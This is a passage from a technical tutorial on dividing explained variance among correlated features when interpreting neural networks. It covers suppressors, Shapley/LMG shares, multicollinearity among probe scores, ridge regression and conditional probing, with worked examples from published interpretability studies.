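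*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses a simple version of the second case. One input is the signal plus noise, the other is the noise alone, and a classifier recovers the signal perfectly by subtracting the second from the first. The paper then derives the results of several popular methods for explaining a model's predictions in a slightly more general setting. Most of them give the noise input some importance, including one that shuffles an input's values and measures how much worse the predictions become. A method based on each input's covariance with the classifier's output gives the noise input no importance.

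Wilming and colleagues consider it a mistake to assign importance to the noise input, because they require an important feature to have a statistical association with the target. That requirement is sensible for someone who wants to learn what distinguishes the classes, but less so for someone who wants to know how the classifier works, since the classifier does subtract the second input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that a high importance score for a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, may mean only that the model uses the attribute to remove related variance from other variables.

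### A sign change in a speech-recognition model

Some authors define suppression as a change in the sign of a coefficient, which can lead to a different conclusion than commonality analysis. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*, tested whether networks represent common phrases such as "pick up" as single units. For the speech-recognition model Whisper, they trained a probe to recognise "up", both as a word and inside longer words, and applied it to phrases made of a verb and "up". If the network stores a phrase as a unit, the probe score for its "up" should be lower. They explained this score by the phrase's frequency and its predictability, meaning how likely "up" is after that verb.

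In the last layer of Whisper's decoder, which produces the text, frequency alone had a coefficient of −0.09 and predictability alone had one of −0.40. When both were included, the coefficient for frequency became positive (0.05) and that for predictability nearly doubled to −0.78. The variance inflation factor was only 1.10, too low to indicate a problem, because it depends on the correlation between the two features (0.31) and not on frequency's weak correlation with the outcome (−0.02).

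Houghton and colleagues conclude that predictability hides a real negative effect of frequency. But frequent phrases may score lower only because "up" is also more predictable in them, which would produce the same change of sign. They reject this alternative because the separate and joint models disagree, but that disagreement would occur under either explanation. The 95% interval for frequency also included zero in both models. Four text models provide better evidence for their conclusion, because the coefficient for frequency stayed negative in them when predictability was included.

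By the definition used in commonality analysis, there is hardly any suppression here. The reported correlations imply a shared part very slightly above zero and a unique contribution from frequency of about 0.0003. They also imply that adding frequency should strengthen the coefficient for predictability by only about 5%, so most of the near-doubling probably has another source, such as the interaction between the two features in the joint model.

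### Rules for dividing shared variance

A researcher who wants one number per feature has to decide what to do with the shared variance. Squared semipartial correlations leave it out, so in the original refusal example neither harm nor tone gets the 0.237. *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (2019) points out that this is a problem for ranking the features, because the ranking might change if we knew where the shared variance belonged. If all of it belonged to tone, tone would have 0.250 and harm only 0.123.

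Sequential allocation, which statistical software often labels Type I, adds the features one at a time and credits each with the resulting increase in R². The first feature therefore gets all the shared variance. Harm gets 0.360 and tone 0.013 when harm enters first, but harm gets 0.123 and tone 0.250 when tone enters first. The shares add up to R² in either order, but they are meaningful only if the researcher has a reason for the order.

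The LMG method, named after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, averages each feature's sequential shares over every possible order. Harm's share is (0.360 + 0.123) / 2 = 0.241 and tone's is (0.250 + 0.013) / 2 = 0.131. With two features, this splits the shared part equally. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) shows that with more features, each share is a weighted average of squared semipartial correlations, one for each possible set of controls drawn from the other features.

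LMG is an application of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Its main conditions are that the shares add up to the total, that two members who add the same amount to every possible group get equal shares, and that a member who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. Averaging over orders assumes that no order is more appropriate than another. Shapley described his value as an assessment based on "either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players" (quoted in Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022, *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*).

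LMG shares also depend on how many versions of a feature the researcher includes. Suppose the developer adds a second harmful-request probe whose scores are practically identical to the first. R² stays at 0.373, but tone's share falls from 0.131 to 0.092, and each harm probe gets 0.140. She can avoid this by treating the two harm probes as one group, an option that Coleman (2022) describes in *The Importance of Variable Importance*. LMG is also hard to compute for many features, because the number of models to fit doubles with each added feature. An exact calculation for the 65 SCRIBE properties would require fitting more than 10¹⁹ models, so researchers with many features average over a random sample of orders.

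### Credit for a feature the network never uses

Suppose a third chat model's tendency to refuse depends only on the harmful-request score, which predicts it perfectly. The rude-tone score still has a correlation of 0.7 with the harmful-request score, and therefore with refusal. Tone explains 0.49 of the variance if it enters first and nothing if it enters second. LMG averages the two and gives tone 0.245, almost a quarter of the variance, although the model never uses tone.

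Herin and colleagues discuss a general form of this result, which they call "Shapley's joke". If the outcome equals one feature, a second feature that has a correlation of ρ with the first gets a share of ρ²/2. The rule that a feature gets nothing if it adds nothing doesn't prevent this, because the rule applies only if the feature adds nothing even as the sole predictor, and any feature that correlates with the outcome explains some of it on its own.

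They propose a proportional rule that does give such a feature zero. It extends PMVD, an earlier method for linear regression that also averages over orders but weights them unequally. With two features, the proportional rule divides the whole R² in proportion to the features' unique contributions. The table compares the rules for all three chat models. Each pair lists the harmful-request score first, then tone or length.

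| Rule | First model (harm / tone) | Second model (harm / length) | Third model (harm / tone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique contributions only | 0.123 / 0.013 | 0.391 / 0.141 | 0.510 / 0 |
| Sequential, harm first | 0.360 / 0.013 | 0.250 / 0.141 | 1 / 0 |
| Sequential, harm second | 0.123 / 0.250 | 0.391 / 0 | 0.510 / 0.490 |
| LMG | 0.241 / 0.131 | 0.320 / 0.070 | 0.755 / 0.245 |
| Proportional | 0.338 / 0.035 | 0.287 / 0.103 | 1 / 0 |
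| R² of the full model | 0.373 | 0.391 | 1 |

In the third model, tone's unique contribution is correctly zero, but harm's is only 0.510 even though harm completely determines refusal. In the second model, length has an LMG share of 0.070, which looks ordinary, and one cannot tell from the two LMG shares that length is a suppressor.

### Choosing a rule

Every figure in a column of the table comes from the same three correlations. Collecting more messages would help estimate those correlations more precisely, but it wouldn't help decide between the rules. The choice of rule is a convention, and it should depend on what the researcher wants to know.

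Unique contributions are the best choice for a claim that one feature adds something beyond the others, because they require no assumption about where the overlap comes from. Leaving out the rude-tone score lowers R² by 0.013, whatever the causes of refusal in the first model.

Sequential allocation makes sense if the researcher knows the causal order from another source. If rudeness raises the network's estimate of harm, harm has no effect on rudeness, and nothing else influences both, then the overlap is due to rudeness, so tone should enter first and get 0.250. The method also suits a researcher testing a new feature, who can enter the established ones first so that the new one gets credit only for the variance they can't explain.

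The argument for LMG is strongest when the causal order is unknown and the shares must add up to R². Coleman defends LMG as a tool for explanation because it is compatible with any causal structure among the features. A feature with a coefficient of zero can still influence the outcome through another feature. For example, rudeness might affect refusal only by raising the estimate of harm. LMG gives such a feature some credit, whereas the proportional rule, PMVD, gives it none. Coleman considers PMVD more suitable for prediction, where a feature with a coefficient of zero is of no use. Herin and colleagues recommend using LMG-style and proportional shares together, because a feature that gets credit only from the LMG-style shares probably gets it through its correlation with other features.

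With two features, the developer doesn't have to choose one of these rules for her readers. If she reports the parts from the commonality analysis (0.123, 0.013 and 0.237), they can calculate every other figure in the table's first column.

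## Multicollinearity inside a network

The harmful-request and rude-tone scores in the refusal example have a correlation of 0.70. The calculations so far didn't depend on the cause of this correlation, but the cause matters when the developer wants to draw conclusions about the network. Rude messages in her dataset may be harmful more often than polite ones. The network may also represent harm and rudeness in overlapping ways, or the rude-tone probe may have learned from its training examples to detect harm.

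The more strongly two scores are correlated, the harder it is to estimate their separate contributions from the data. Statisticians call this problem multicollinearity when one feature is nearly a linear combination of the others.

### Labels, scores and directions

Researchers who call two features correlated may mean their labels, their probe scores or their directions. The developer could calculate the label correlation without a network, by asking people to rate every message for harm and rudeness. The score correlation also depends on the network and the two probes. The angle between the directions depends only on the probes' weights, so it stays the same when she applies the probes to new messages. Papers usually report the cosine of this angle, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

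Probe scores can be more or less correlated with each other than their labels are. Suppose the labels for harm and rudeness correlate at 0.5, and each score correlates at 0.8 with its own label. If the probes' errors are unrelated to the labels and to each other, the scores correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32. If the errors are identical but still unrelated to the labels, the correlation rises by 0.36, to 0.68. Controlling for a probe score can therefore give a different result from controlling for its label.

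The link between scores and directions is a formula. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights of the two probes, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which lists the variance of each number in the activation and the covariance of each pair. Then

correlation of scores = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

cosine of directions = w₁ᵀw₂ / √(w₁ᵀw₁ × w₂ᵀw₂)

The two quantities differ only in Σ, so they agree for every pair of directions only if all entries of the activation have the same variance and are uncorrelated.

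Two probes can have very different directions and still produce highly correlated scores. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, x and y, each with a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.9. One probe uses only x, with weights (1, 0), and the other uses only y, with weights (0, 1). Their directions are at right angles, but their scores correlate at 0.9.

Now suppose the probes' weights on x and y are (3, 1) and (3, −1). The cosine is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8, so the directions are only 37 degrees apart. If x has a variance of 1, y has a variance of 9 and the two are uncorrelated, the covariance of the scores is 9 × 1 − 1 × 9 = 0. The opposite weights on y are smaller than the shared weight on x, but y's higher variance makes their contributions to the covariance cancel.

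### Why the angle depends on the inner product

We can change the angle in the second example without changing any score. If we measure x in units a third as large, its values triple and its weight in each probe falls from 3 to 1. The weight vectors are now (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes the general case. If we multiply every activation by an invertible matrix A, all the probe scores stay the same as long as we multiply the probe weights by the inverse transpose of A. Correlations between scores therefore don't change, but cosines between probe weights generally do unless A only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales the activations. A steering direction that is the difference between two average activations is multiplied by A itself, so its cosine with a probe's weights also depends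 on the choice of coordinates.

An inner product is a rule for calculating the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. The ordinary one multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that training gives no reason to prefer the ordinary inner product at a language model's output. The model has one output vector for the context and one for each possible next word, and the probabilities depend only on the products of the context vector with the word vectors. Multiplying all word vectors by an invertible matrix A and all context vectors by the inverse transpose of A leaves every probability unchanged. The training objective depends only on these probabilities, so it is the same for every choice of A.

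Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product by a principle about meaning. Concepts that can vary freely of each other should be at right angles, such as language and gender in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". They assume that such concepts are unrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary, and arrive at

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where a and b are two concept directions and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, counting each word once. The principle doesn't determine this formula completely, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they had no principle for picking this version from the remaining options. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives an equivalent recipe, which is to rescale the word vectors until they are uncorrelated with equal variances (known as whitening) and then use the ordinary inner product.

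*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that whitening puts almost everything at right angles. In its experiments, words for joy were centred near zero on an axis for sadness, though one would expect opposites to have negative values. Categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster" and "penguin", showed the same pattern, and so did word vectors from an untrained model. High dimension contributes to this, because the cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n, or 0.014 for the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen3-32B. A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that a network keeps two concepts separate.

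Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained network are facts about that network, but they argue that a researcher who wants to generalise should first check that the angles are stable across training runs. The problem is worst for the query and key vectors that a network compares to compute attention, because in standard attention the weights can absorb any invertible change to these vectors without affecting the network's output. For the developer's regression, only the correlation between scores matters.

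### Where the correlation comes from

The first source of multicollinearity is co-occurrence in text. Park and colleagues note that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could learn to use information about gender. Splitting an activation into a part along a concept's directions and a part perpendicular to them doesn't remove this kind of dependence. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) identifies the preceding text as a common cause that makes the two parts statistically dependent.

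A network may represent more features than its activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles. A common model treats the activation as a constant plus the sum of each feature's strength times its direction. Suppose two features have uncorrelated strengths of equal variance, and their directions have a cosine of 0.3. A probe along the first feature's direction also picks up 0.3 times the strength of the second, and vice versa. The two probes' scores then correlate at 0.6 / 1.09 = 0.55, although the features are uncorrelated. With only two features, each probe could avoid this interference by using a direction at right angles to the other feature's. But when features outnumber dimensions, no set of linear probes can separate them all.

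The probe's own training set is another source of collinearity. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained probes on a network that detects melanoma, using photographs of skin with and without various medical signs. The probe for regular vascular structures had a cosine of 0.11 with the probe for irregular ones, although the two signs are opposites, and zero or negative cosines with all the other probes. Nicolson and colleagues suspect the cosine was positive because both probes used the same photographs without vascular structures as negative examples.

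Geometry supports the suspicion that shared negative examples make directions similar. If each direction is the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative examples, two directions with the same negative examples subtract the same average. If the two positive averages and the shared negative average are equally far apart, the directions have a cosine of 0.5, whatever the features are. In the melanoma study, the directions for opposite features were no longer similar when the negative examples were random images. But the probes for medical signs were then only 50–65% accurate, so this is weak evidence.

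### Red objects and triangles

Nicolson and colleagues also deliberately varied the correlation between being red and being a triangle. They generated images containing four objects, each with a colour, a shape and a texture, and trained a small image-recognition network on each of three versions of the dataset. In the first version, all combinations were equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but triangles could also be blue or green. In the third, all red objects were triangles and all triangles were red.

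For each concept, they trained 30 linear probes to separate images of that concept from random images, and compared the probes' directions. The red and triangle directions had no positive association in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two probes for the same concept.

This shows that the association in the data affects the directions, but not whether the effect comes from the network or the probe. The probe images followed the same restrictions as the network's training images. In the second version, every positive example for red therefore contained only red triangles, so the probe could learn to use shape even if the network represented shape and colour separately. In the third version, the positive examples for red and for triangle were the same kind of image, so the two probes had to be similar whatever the network had learned.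 Red and triangle were exactly collinear in these images, so no analysis of them could separate the two concepts.

The association also affected the TCAV score, a popular measure of a concept's influence. The score is the share of a class's images for which a small step along the concept's direction raises the network's output for that class. In the first network, only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers for the class "striped triangles". In the second, red also had a high score, although the class is not defined by colour.

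Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that the second network used red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. This is good evidence that the network didn't need red, because many triangles were other colours. But every red object in this dataset was a triangle, so the network could have treated red as extra evidence for a triangle without making any mistakes. The high score for red may be misleading, as they conclude, or it may be partly correct.

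### The variance inflation factor

The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures how much multicollinearity affects the estimate of a feature's coefficient. For feature j it is

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²ⱼ)

where R²ⱼ is the share of the feature's own variance that the other features explain. With a single control, R²ⱼ is the square of the correlation between the two features. The harmful-request and rude-tone scores therefore both have a VIF of 1 / (1 − 0.70²) = 1.96.

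With n messages, the variance of an estimated standardised coefficient β is roughly VIF × (1 − R²) / n, where R² is the full model's. If the VIF is 5, the developer needs about five times as many messages to estimate β as precisely as she could with uncorrelated features, provided the unexplained variance stays the same. The table's baseline is 100 messages with uncorrelated features.

| Correlation between the two features | VIF | Increase in standard error | Messages needed | Unique contribution if β is 0.3 |
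|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | 100 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.15 times | 133 | 0.068 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 times | 526 | 0.017 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 7.1 times | 5,025 | 0.002 |

The last column uses the earlier relation between β and the semipartial correlation, with the tolerance written as 1 / VIF:

semipartial = β / √VIF

This holds because β is the predicted change in the outcome when the feature changes by one standard deviation, but the part of the feature that the controls can't predict has a standard deviation of only √(1 − R²ⱼ), or 1 / √VIF. Multiplying β by this smaller standard deviation gives the semipartial correlation. In the refusal example, √VIF is 1.40, so harm's β of 0.490 becomes 0.350 and tone's β of 0.157 becomes 0.112, the same values as before.

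Multicollinearity makes β unstable, so it may be strongly positive in one sample and strongly negative in the next. The semipartial correlation stays small, because the feature has little variation of its own. A tiny unique contribution with a VIF of 50 therefore doesn't show that the network ignores the feature, since at that VIF even a β of 0.3 would add only 0.002 to R².

With several controls, a table of pairwise correlations may not show multicollinearity. For example, if a feature correlates at only 0.31 with each of ten mutually uncorrelated controls, the controls together explain about 96% of the feature's variance, which gives a VIF of about 26.

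### More dimensions than examples

The developer's regression has two predictors. A probe uses every number in the activation as a predictor, and these numbers often outnumber the training examples. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per activation. If a researcher trains a probe on 1,000 examples, the activations vary along at most 999 dimensions once she subtracts their mean. Each number is then usually an exact linear combination of the others in the training set, so its VIF is infinite.

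Infinitely many probes now fit the training labels perfectly. The weights can change along at least 3,097 dimensions without affecting any training score, but these changes do affect scores on new examples and the probe's angle with other directions. A probe can also fit randomly shuffled labels perfectly, so the training R² is no guide to what the activations represent.

Correlations between probe scores are uninformative on the training set too. If two probes fit their labels perfectly, their training scores equal the labels and so correlate exactly as the labels do. On held-out examples, the researcher has only two scores per example and can estimate their correlation and VIF in the usual way.

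### What ridge regression repairs

Ridge regression is a common solution. Instead of minimising only the sum of squared prediction errors, it minimises

sum of squared errors + α × sum of squared weights

where α sets the strength of the penalty. For any positive α there is exactly one solution, even when dimensions outnumber examples. The weights vary less from sample to sample, and a well-chosen α usually improves predictions on new data.

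But ridge regression doesn't identify which of two correlated features is responsible for an outcome. In the invented chat model, refusals depend only on the harmful-request score, so the true coefficients are 1 for harm and 0 for rude tone. When the correlation between the scores is 0.70 and α is a tenth of the number of messages, ridge estimates 0.85 for harm and 0.10 for tone. When the correlation is 0.99, the estimates are nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.43.

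This happens because the ridge penalty shrinks coefficients most in the directions where the data vary least. When two scores correlate at 0.99, their sum varies a lot and their difference hardly varies. In this example, ridge keeps 95% of the coefficient on the sum but only 9% of the coefficient on the difference, and the difference distinguishes harm from tone. Ridge therefore stabilizes the estimates partly by discounting the evidence that could separate the features.

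Rescaling some of the numbers in the activation can also produce a different probe because, as Yao and colleagues note, the penalty treats all weights alike only in one choice of coordinates.

Researchers can still use ridge regression to measure a gain in prediction, provided they don't read the coefficients as contributions. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, predicted how similar eight language models' activations were for pairs of nouns. Their baseline used similarities from two older models and the average of the other seven models, and reached an R² of 0.569 on held-out words. Adding similarities based on each model's own choices in a word-matching task raised R² by 0.022, while adding similarities from a free-association task raised it by only 0.002. Adding both raised it by 0.018, less than word-matching alone, which is possible because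 an extra predictor can worsen predictions on held-out data.

### Birth years and populations in four language models

Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, used partial correlation to study features that overlap in this way. They asked Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 (3B and 32B) factual questions about people and places, such as "In what year was X born?" or "What is the area of X?", and recorded the activation at the last token of each question.

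With 1,000 training examples per attribute, they had fewer examples than activation dimensions, so they used partial least squares. This method reduces the activations to a few dimensions chosen for their covariance with the label, then fits a linear regression on those dimensions. They tested the probes on 402 people with a known birth year, death year and start of working life, and 777 places with a known area, elevation, population, latitude and longitude.

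A probe for one attribute could often predict another. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe for start of work predicted birth year more accurately than the probe for birth year did. Some correlations between a probe's predictions and another attribute were larger than the correlation between the two attributes' true values, and Takagi and colleagues conclude that the models exaggerate real-world relationships.

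To separate the attributes, they calculated two partial rank correlations for each probe. Fidelity is the correlation between the probe's predictions and the attribute it was meant to predict, controlling for the true value of a second attribute. To measure contamination, they applied the same probe to questions about the second attribute and correlated its predictions with that attribute, controlling for the first. The results across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

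| Probe trained on | Second attribute | Fidelity | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | Start of work | peak above 0.3 | below 0.2 |
| Start of work | Birth year | below 0.2 | above 0.4 |
| Population | Area | above 0.7 | below 0.3 |
| Area | Population | below 0.6 | above 0.4 |

The asymmetry between birth year and start of work also appeared in Qwen2.5-32B, with less contamination. Takagi and colleagues infer that the attributes share a subspace, meaning the network represents them along some of the same dimensions. They think birth year and population dominate because the models have seen more about these two attributes in training.

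### Do these results establish a shared subspace?

For birth year and start of work, a simpler explanation fits the asymmetry about as well. In a larger sample of 8,094 people, the two years had a rank correlation of 0.98, which implies a VIF of about 25. Controlling for either year leaves only 4% of the variance in the other, and the partial correlations describe only this remainder.

Suppose a network represents birth year and nothing at all about when people started work. Both probes will then learn to read birth year, since it predicts both labels. Suppose their scores correlate at 0.90 with the true birth year, and with start of work only through birth year, at 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882. Controlling for start of work, the correlation with birth year is

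(0.90 − 0.882 × 0.98) / √((1 − 0.882²) × (1 − 0.98²)) = 0.38

The birth-year probe would have a fidelity of 0.38 and a contamination of 0. The probe for start of work would have a fidelity of 0 and a contamination of 0.38. This is close to the pattern in the table, but it comes from a network that represents only one of the two attributes, so they can't share a subspace. A low fidelity also doesn't imply a poor or mixed probe, because here the birth-year probe reads only birth year.

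The results for places are harder to attribute to collinearity, because area and population had a rank correlation of only 0.57 in a larger sample, which gives a VIF of 1.5. The area probe's fidelity, just below 0.6, suggests that it responds to information about area that population doesn't provide. Its contamination shows that, on questions about population, its predictions follow population beyond what area explains. A shared direction for size would produce this result, but the probe might also have learned to predict area from population, reading population along a direction that the network doesn't use for area.

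Correlations between predictions and labels can't distinguish these possibilities, because directions at right angles can have strongly correlated scores. Fidelity and contamination are also calculated from different questions, so they aren't two parts of one set of scores. Each calculation controls for only one attribute, a limitation that Takagi and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a place's type, such as village or country, could influence both its area and its population.

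In a second experiment, Takagi and colleagues placed questions and answers about other people or places before the main question. The models' answers shifted towards the average of the example answers, even after controlling for the true answer. The effect grew with the number of examples and was larger in the smaller models. With eight examples, the probes' readings also followed the example average. This suggests that numbers in the prompt can move the activation along the directions that the probe reads. But the examples always concerned the same attribute as the main question, so the experiment doesn't test whether two different attributes share those directions. The paper cites earlier work that addresses this question more directly, in which changing one numerical attribute inside a model also changed others.

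## Measuring what one feature adds in a probe

Takagi and colleagues trained each probe on one attribute and controlled for a second only when they analysed the predictions. A researcher can instead build the control into the probe. Some methods do this by predicting a label from the control and the activation together, while others, like the encoding probe, predict the activation from several features at once.

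### Conditional probing

A word's identity is usually enough to predict its grammatical category. To find out whether a layer contains information about the category beyond what the word's identity provides, researchers used to train one probe on the layer's activations and another on a baseline, such as the fixed vector the network assigns to each word at its input. They then subtracted the baseline probe's score from the activation probe's score.

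Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Conditional probing* why subtracting a baseline probe's performance from an activation probe's fails to measure what the activation adds. An activation might contain the category of ambiguous words, such as "run", but nothing about other words. Ambiguous words are fairly rare, so the probe on this activation does worse than the baseline probe and the difference is negative, even though the activation contains exactly the information that the baseline lacks.

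For a continuous label, we can write down what the subtraction measures. If A is the activation and B the baseline, then

R²(A) − R²(B) = [R²(A and B) − R²(B)] − [R²(A and B) − R²(A)]

The first bracket is what the activation adds to the baseline, and the second is what the baseline adds to the activation. Subtracting the scores of two separate probes therefore also subtracts whatever only the baseline explains. Suppose the baseline explains 60% of the label's variance and the activation explains a different 30%. The activation adds 0.30 to the baseline, but the subtraction gives −0.30.

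Conditional probing measures what an activation adds to a baseline. The researcher trains one probe on the baseline and activation joined into a single vector, and a second on the same vector with zeros in place of the activation. The difference between the two scores does not depend on whether the activation also contains information the baseline supplies.

Hewitt and colleagues measured this difference in bits because their labels were categories. It is the reduction in the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. They call it conditional V-information, where V is the set of functions that the probe may use. The restriction to V is essential because no layer can contain more information than the text it was computed from, just as a decrypted message contains no more information about its topic than the encrypted one. A layer can only make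 information easier to extract, and one way to define "easy" is that a linear probe can extract it.

### Part of speech in ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and colleagues tried the method on two text models now mainly of historical interest. They trained linear probes for five properties and used each model's input layer as the baseline. For ELMo, which has only two layers above its input, the results for four of the properties, in bits, were as follows.

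| Property | Layer 1, subtraction | Layer 2, subtraction | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

When we subtract the word vector's probing score from each layer's score, layer 2 has 0.04 bits less information about part of speech than layer 1. Conditional probing, which measures what each layer adds to the word vector, halves that gap. The half it removes was there because layer 2 keeps less of the information that the word vector already supplies.

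These differences are small, and the estimates can evidently be off by 0.01 bits. For sentiment in layer 1, the conditional figure is lower than the subtraction figure, which could not happen with the best possible probes because a probe can always give the baseline zero weight.

The pattern was clearer in RoBERTa, which has twelve layers above its input. Measured by subtraction, part-of-speech information declined in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information also available from the word vector declined, while the rest persisted much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, the choice of method made no difference.

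### The gain as a squared semipartial correlation

When the label is continuous and the probes are linear, the gain from conditional probing is R² with the activation minus R² without it. This gain is the activation's unique contribution, a squared semipartial correlation for a block of many numbers instead of a single feature. We can also compute it from residuals. We subtract from each number in the activation its best linear prediction from the baseline, then find the linear combination of residuals that best predicts the label. The squared correlation between this combination and the label equals the gain.

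Tikhomirova and Wulff left open whether their probes for age of acquisition relied mostly on word frequency, and conditional probing could answer this. In the children's reading data, frequency alone explains 23% of the variance in age of acquisition. Suppose that frequency and a layer's activations together explain 60%. The activations then add 37 percentage points, so they must contain relevant information besides frequency. If they added nothing, frequency would be enough to explain the probe's success.

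Qin and Isik (2025), in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, used the residual method to compare two sets of features for predicting how people rate short silent videos of two people, for example on whether the two face each other. The first set was 270 numbers giving the three-dimensional positions of 45 body joints per person. The second was 12 numbers giving each person's position and facing direction. Qin and Isik predicted the joint positions from the 12 numbers with ridge regression, subtracted these predictions from the actual positions, and used the remainder to predict the ratings.

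The remaining correlations with the five ratings ranged from 0.035 to 0.241, so the residual joints explained less than 6% of the variance in any rating. With only 47 test videos, the standard error of such a correlation is about 0.15, so a moderate contribution from the joints is still possible. The correlations also depended heavily on which features were removed. For ratings of whether people face each other, the joints' correlation was 0.75 after Qin and Isik removed position alone, 0.68 after they removed direction alone, and 0.08 after they removed both.

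### Dividing the gain by the headroom

A gain of 0.37 may be large or small depending on how much there was to gain. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the R² that the best predictor can reach from a chosen set of simple inputs. The ceiling is the R² that the best predictor can reach from the network's full input. Garg calls the distance between them the headroom, and one version of the proposal divides the gain from conditional probing by it:

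share of headroom = (R² with baseline and activation − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the ceiling is 1 and the floor is the R² of the baseline, this becomes

(R² with the activation − R² without it) / (1 − R² without it)

which is the squared partial correlation. (Garg's floor allows nonlinear predictors, so the match with the ordinary partial correlation is exact only if every predictor is linear.) In the age-of-acquisition example, the squared partial correlation is 0.37 / 0.77 = 0.48. But adults' reports of when they learned a word contain noise that no network could predict from the word. If the ceiling were 0.80, the share of headroom would be 0.37 / 0.57 = 0.65.

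An experiment with small transformers shows why the ceiling matters. Garg trained them to estimate an effect from several simulated studies. Each study reported a result and its sampling variance. The true effects also varied between studies by a hidden amount, which the network had to infer to weight the studies correctly. The probe's label was the logarithm of the total weight, and the floor used only the reported sampling variances.

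When Garg moved the trained networks to data with much more sampling noise, the gain from conditional probing fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because noisier results reveal less about the hidden variation. As a share of the headroom, the gain was 0.95 on both kinds of data, so the smaller gain doesn't mean that the activations had lost half their information. The squared partial correlation would still have fallen, from about 0.59 to 0.34 or less, because the floor was only 0.01 at first and 0.09 afterwards.

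One label's share can stay stable even when the networks predict poorly after the data changes. On the original data, their prediction errors were within 3% of those of an ideal estimator given the hidden variation, but on the noisier data, their errors were more than twice as large as the ideal estimator's.

### Published probes with a floor

Garg also calculated floors for several well-known probes of language models, using simple descriptions of the input such as the frequencies of short letter sequences. For these probes, Garg used a different version of the share, which compares the floor with the score of a probe on the activation alone, and set the ceiling to 1. The table gives accuracy for every probe except New York, for which it gives R².

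| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello board as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Locations within New York City (Llama-2 70B) | 0.33 | 0.36 | about 0.04 |
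| Age, gender, education or social status of a chat user | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | within the floor's margin of error |

The results for truth depend on how Marks and Tegmark tested their probes. When they trained and tested on the same set of number comparisons, a classifier using only the wording scored 0.97 or higher. That classifier did no better than chance on translations between Spanish and English, but the probe on the activations still worked. For places around the world, letter sequences in the names alone gave an R² of 0.61, and Gurnee and Tegmark's probes explained well over half of the remaining variance.

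The Othello result shows the danger of comparing separate probes. Li and colleagues had trained a network on sequences of moves and probed it for the state of the board. Garg's floor was based on which player had placed each disc and ignored flips, in which a player turns over the opponent's discs. The linear probe for black and white scored below this floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. But a linear probe that labels discs relative to the player about to move was 99% accurate, so the activations add a lot to the record of who placed each disc, even though the black-and-white probe's share was negative.

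The results also depend on how much the floor includes. Every activation is computed from the input, so if the floor were a sufficiently powerful predictor with access to the whole input, no probe could outperform it. Garg therefore recommends choosing the floor before looking at the probe scores and, where there is no obvious choice, reporting several floors, each including more than the last. No floor of this kind can settle the question for the chat users, because the conversations were written to reveal the attributes.

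### Predicting activations from features

Shen and colleagues put the activation on the other side of the equation. For the speech model wav2vec2, they took about 230,000 short slices of recorded audiobooks and described each slice with five sets of features:

- acoustics, with 25 measurements such as pitch and loudness
- phonetics, the probability of each speech sound
- speaker, a separate yes-or-no variable for each reader
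- syntax, which includes the word's grammatical category, its depth in the sentence's syntax tree and its position in the sentence
- lexicon, the word's fastText vector of 100 numbers.

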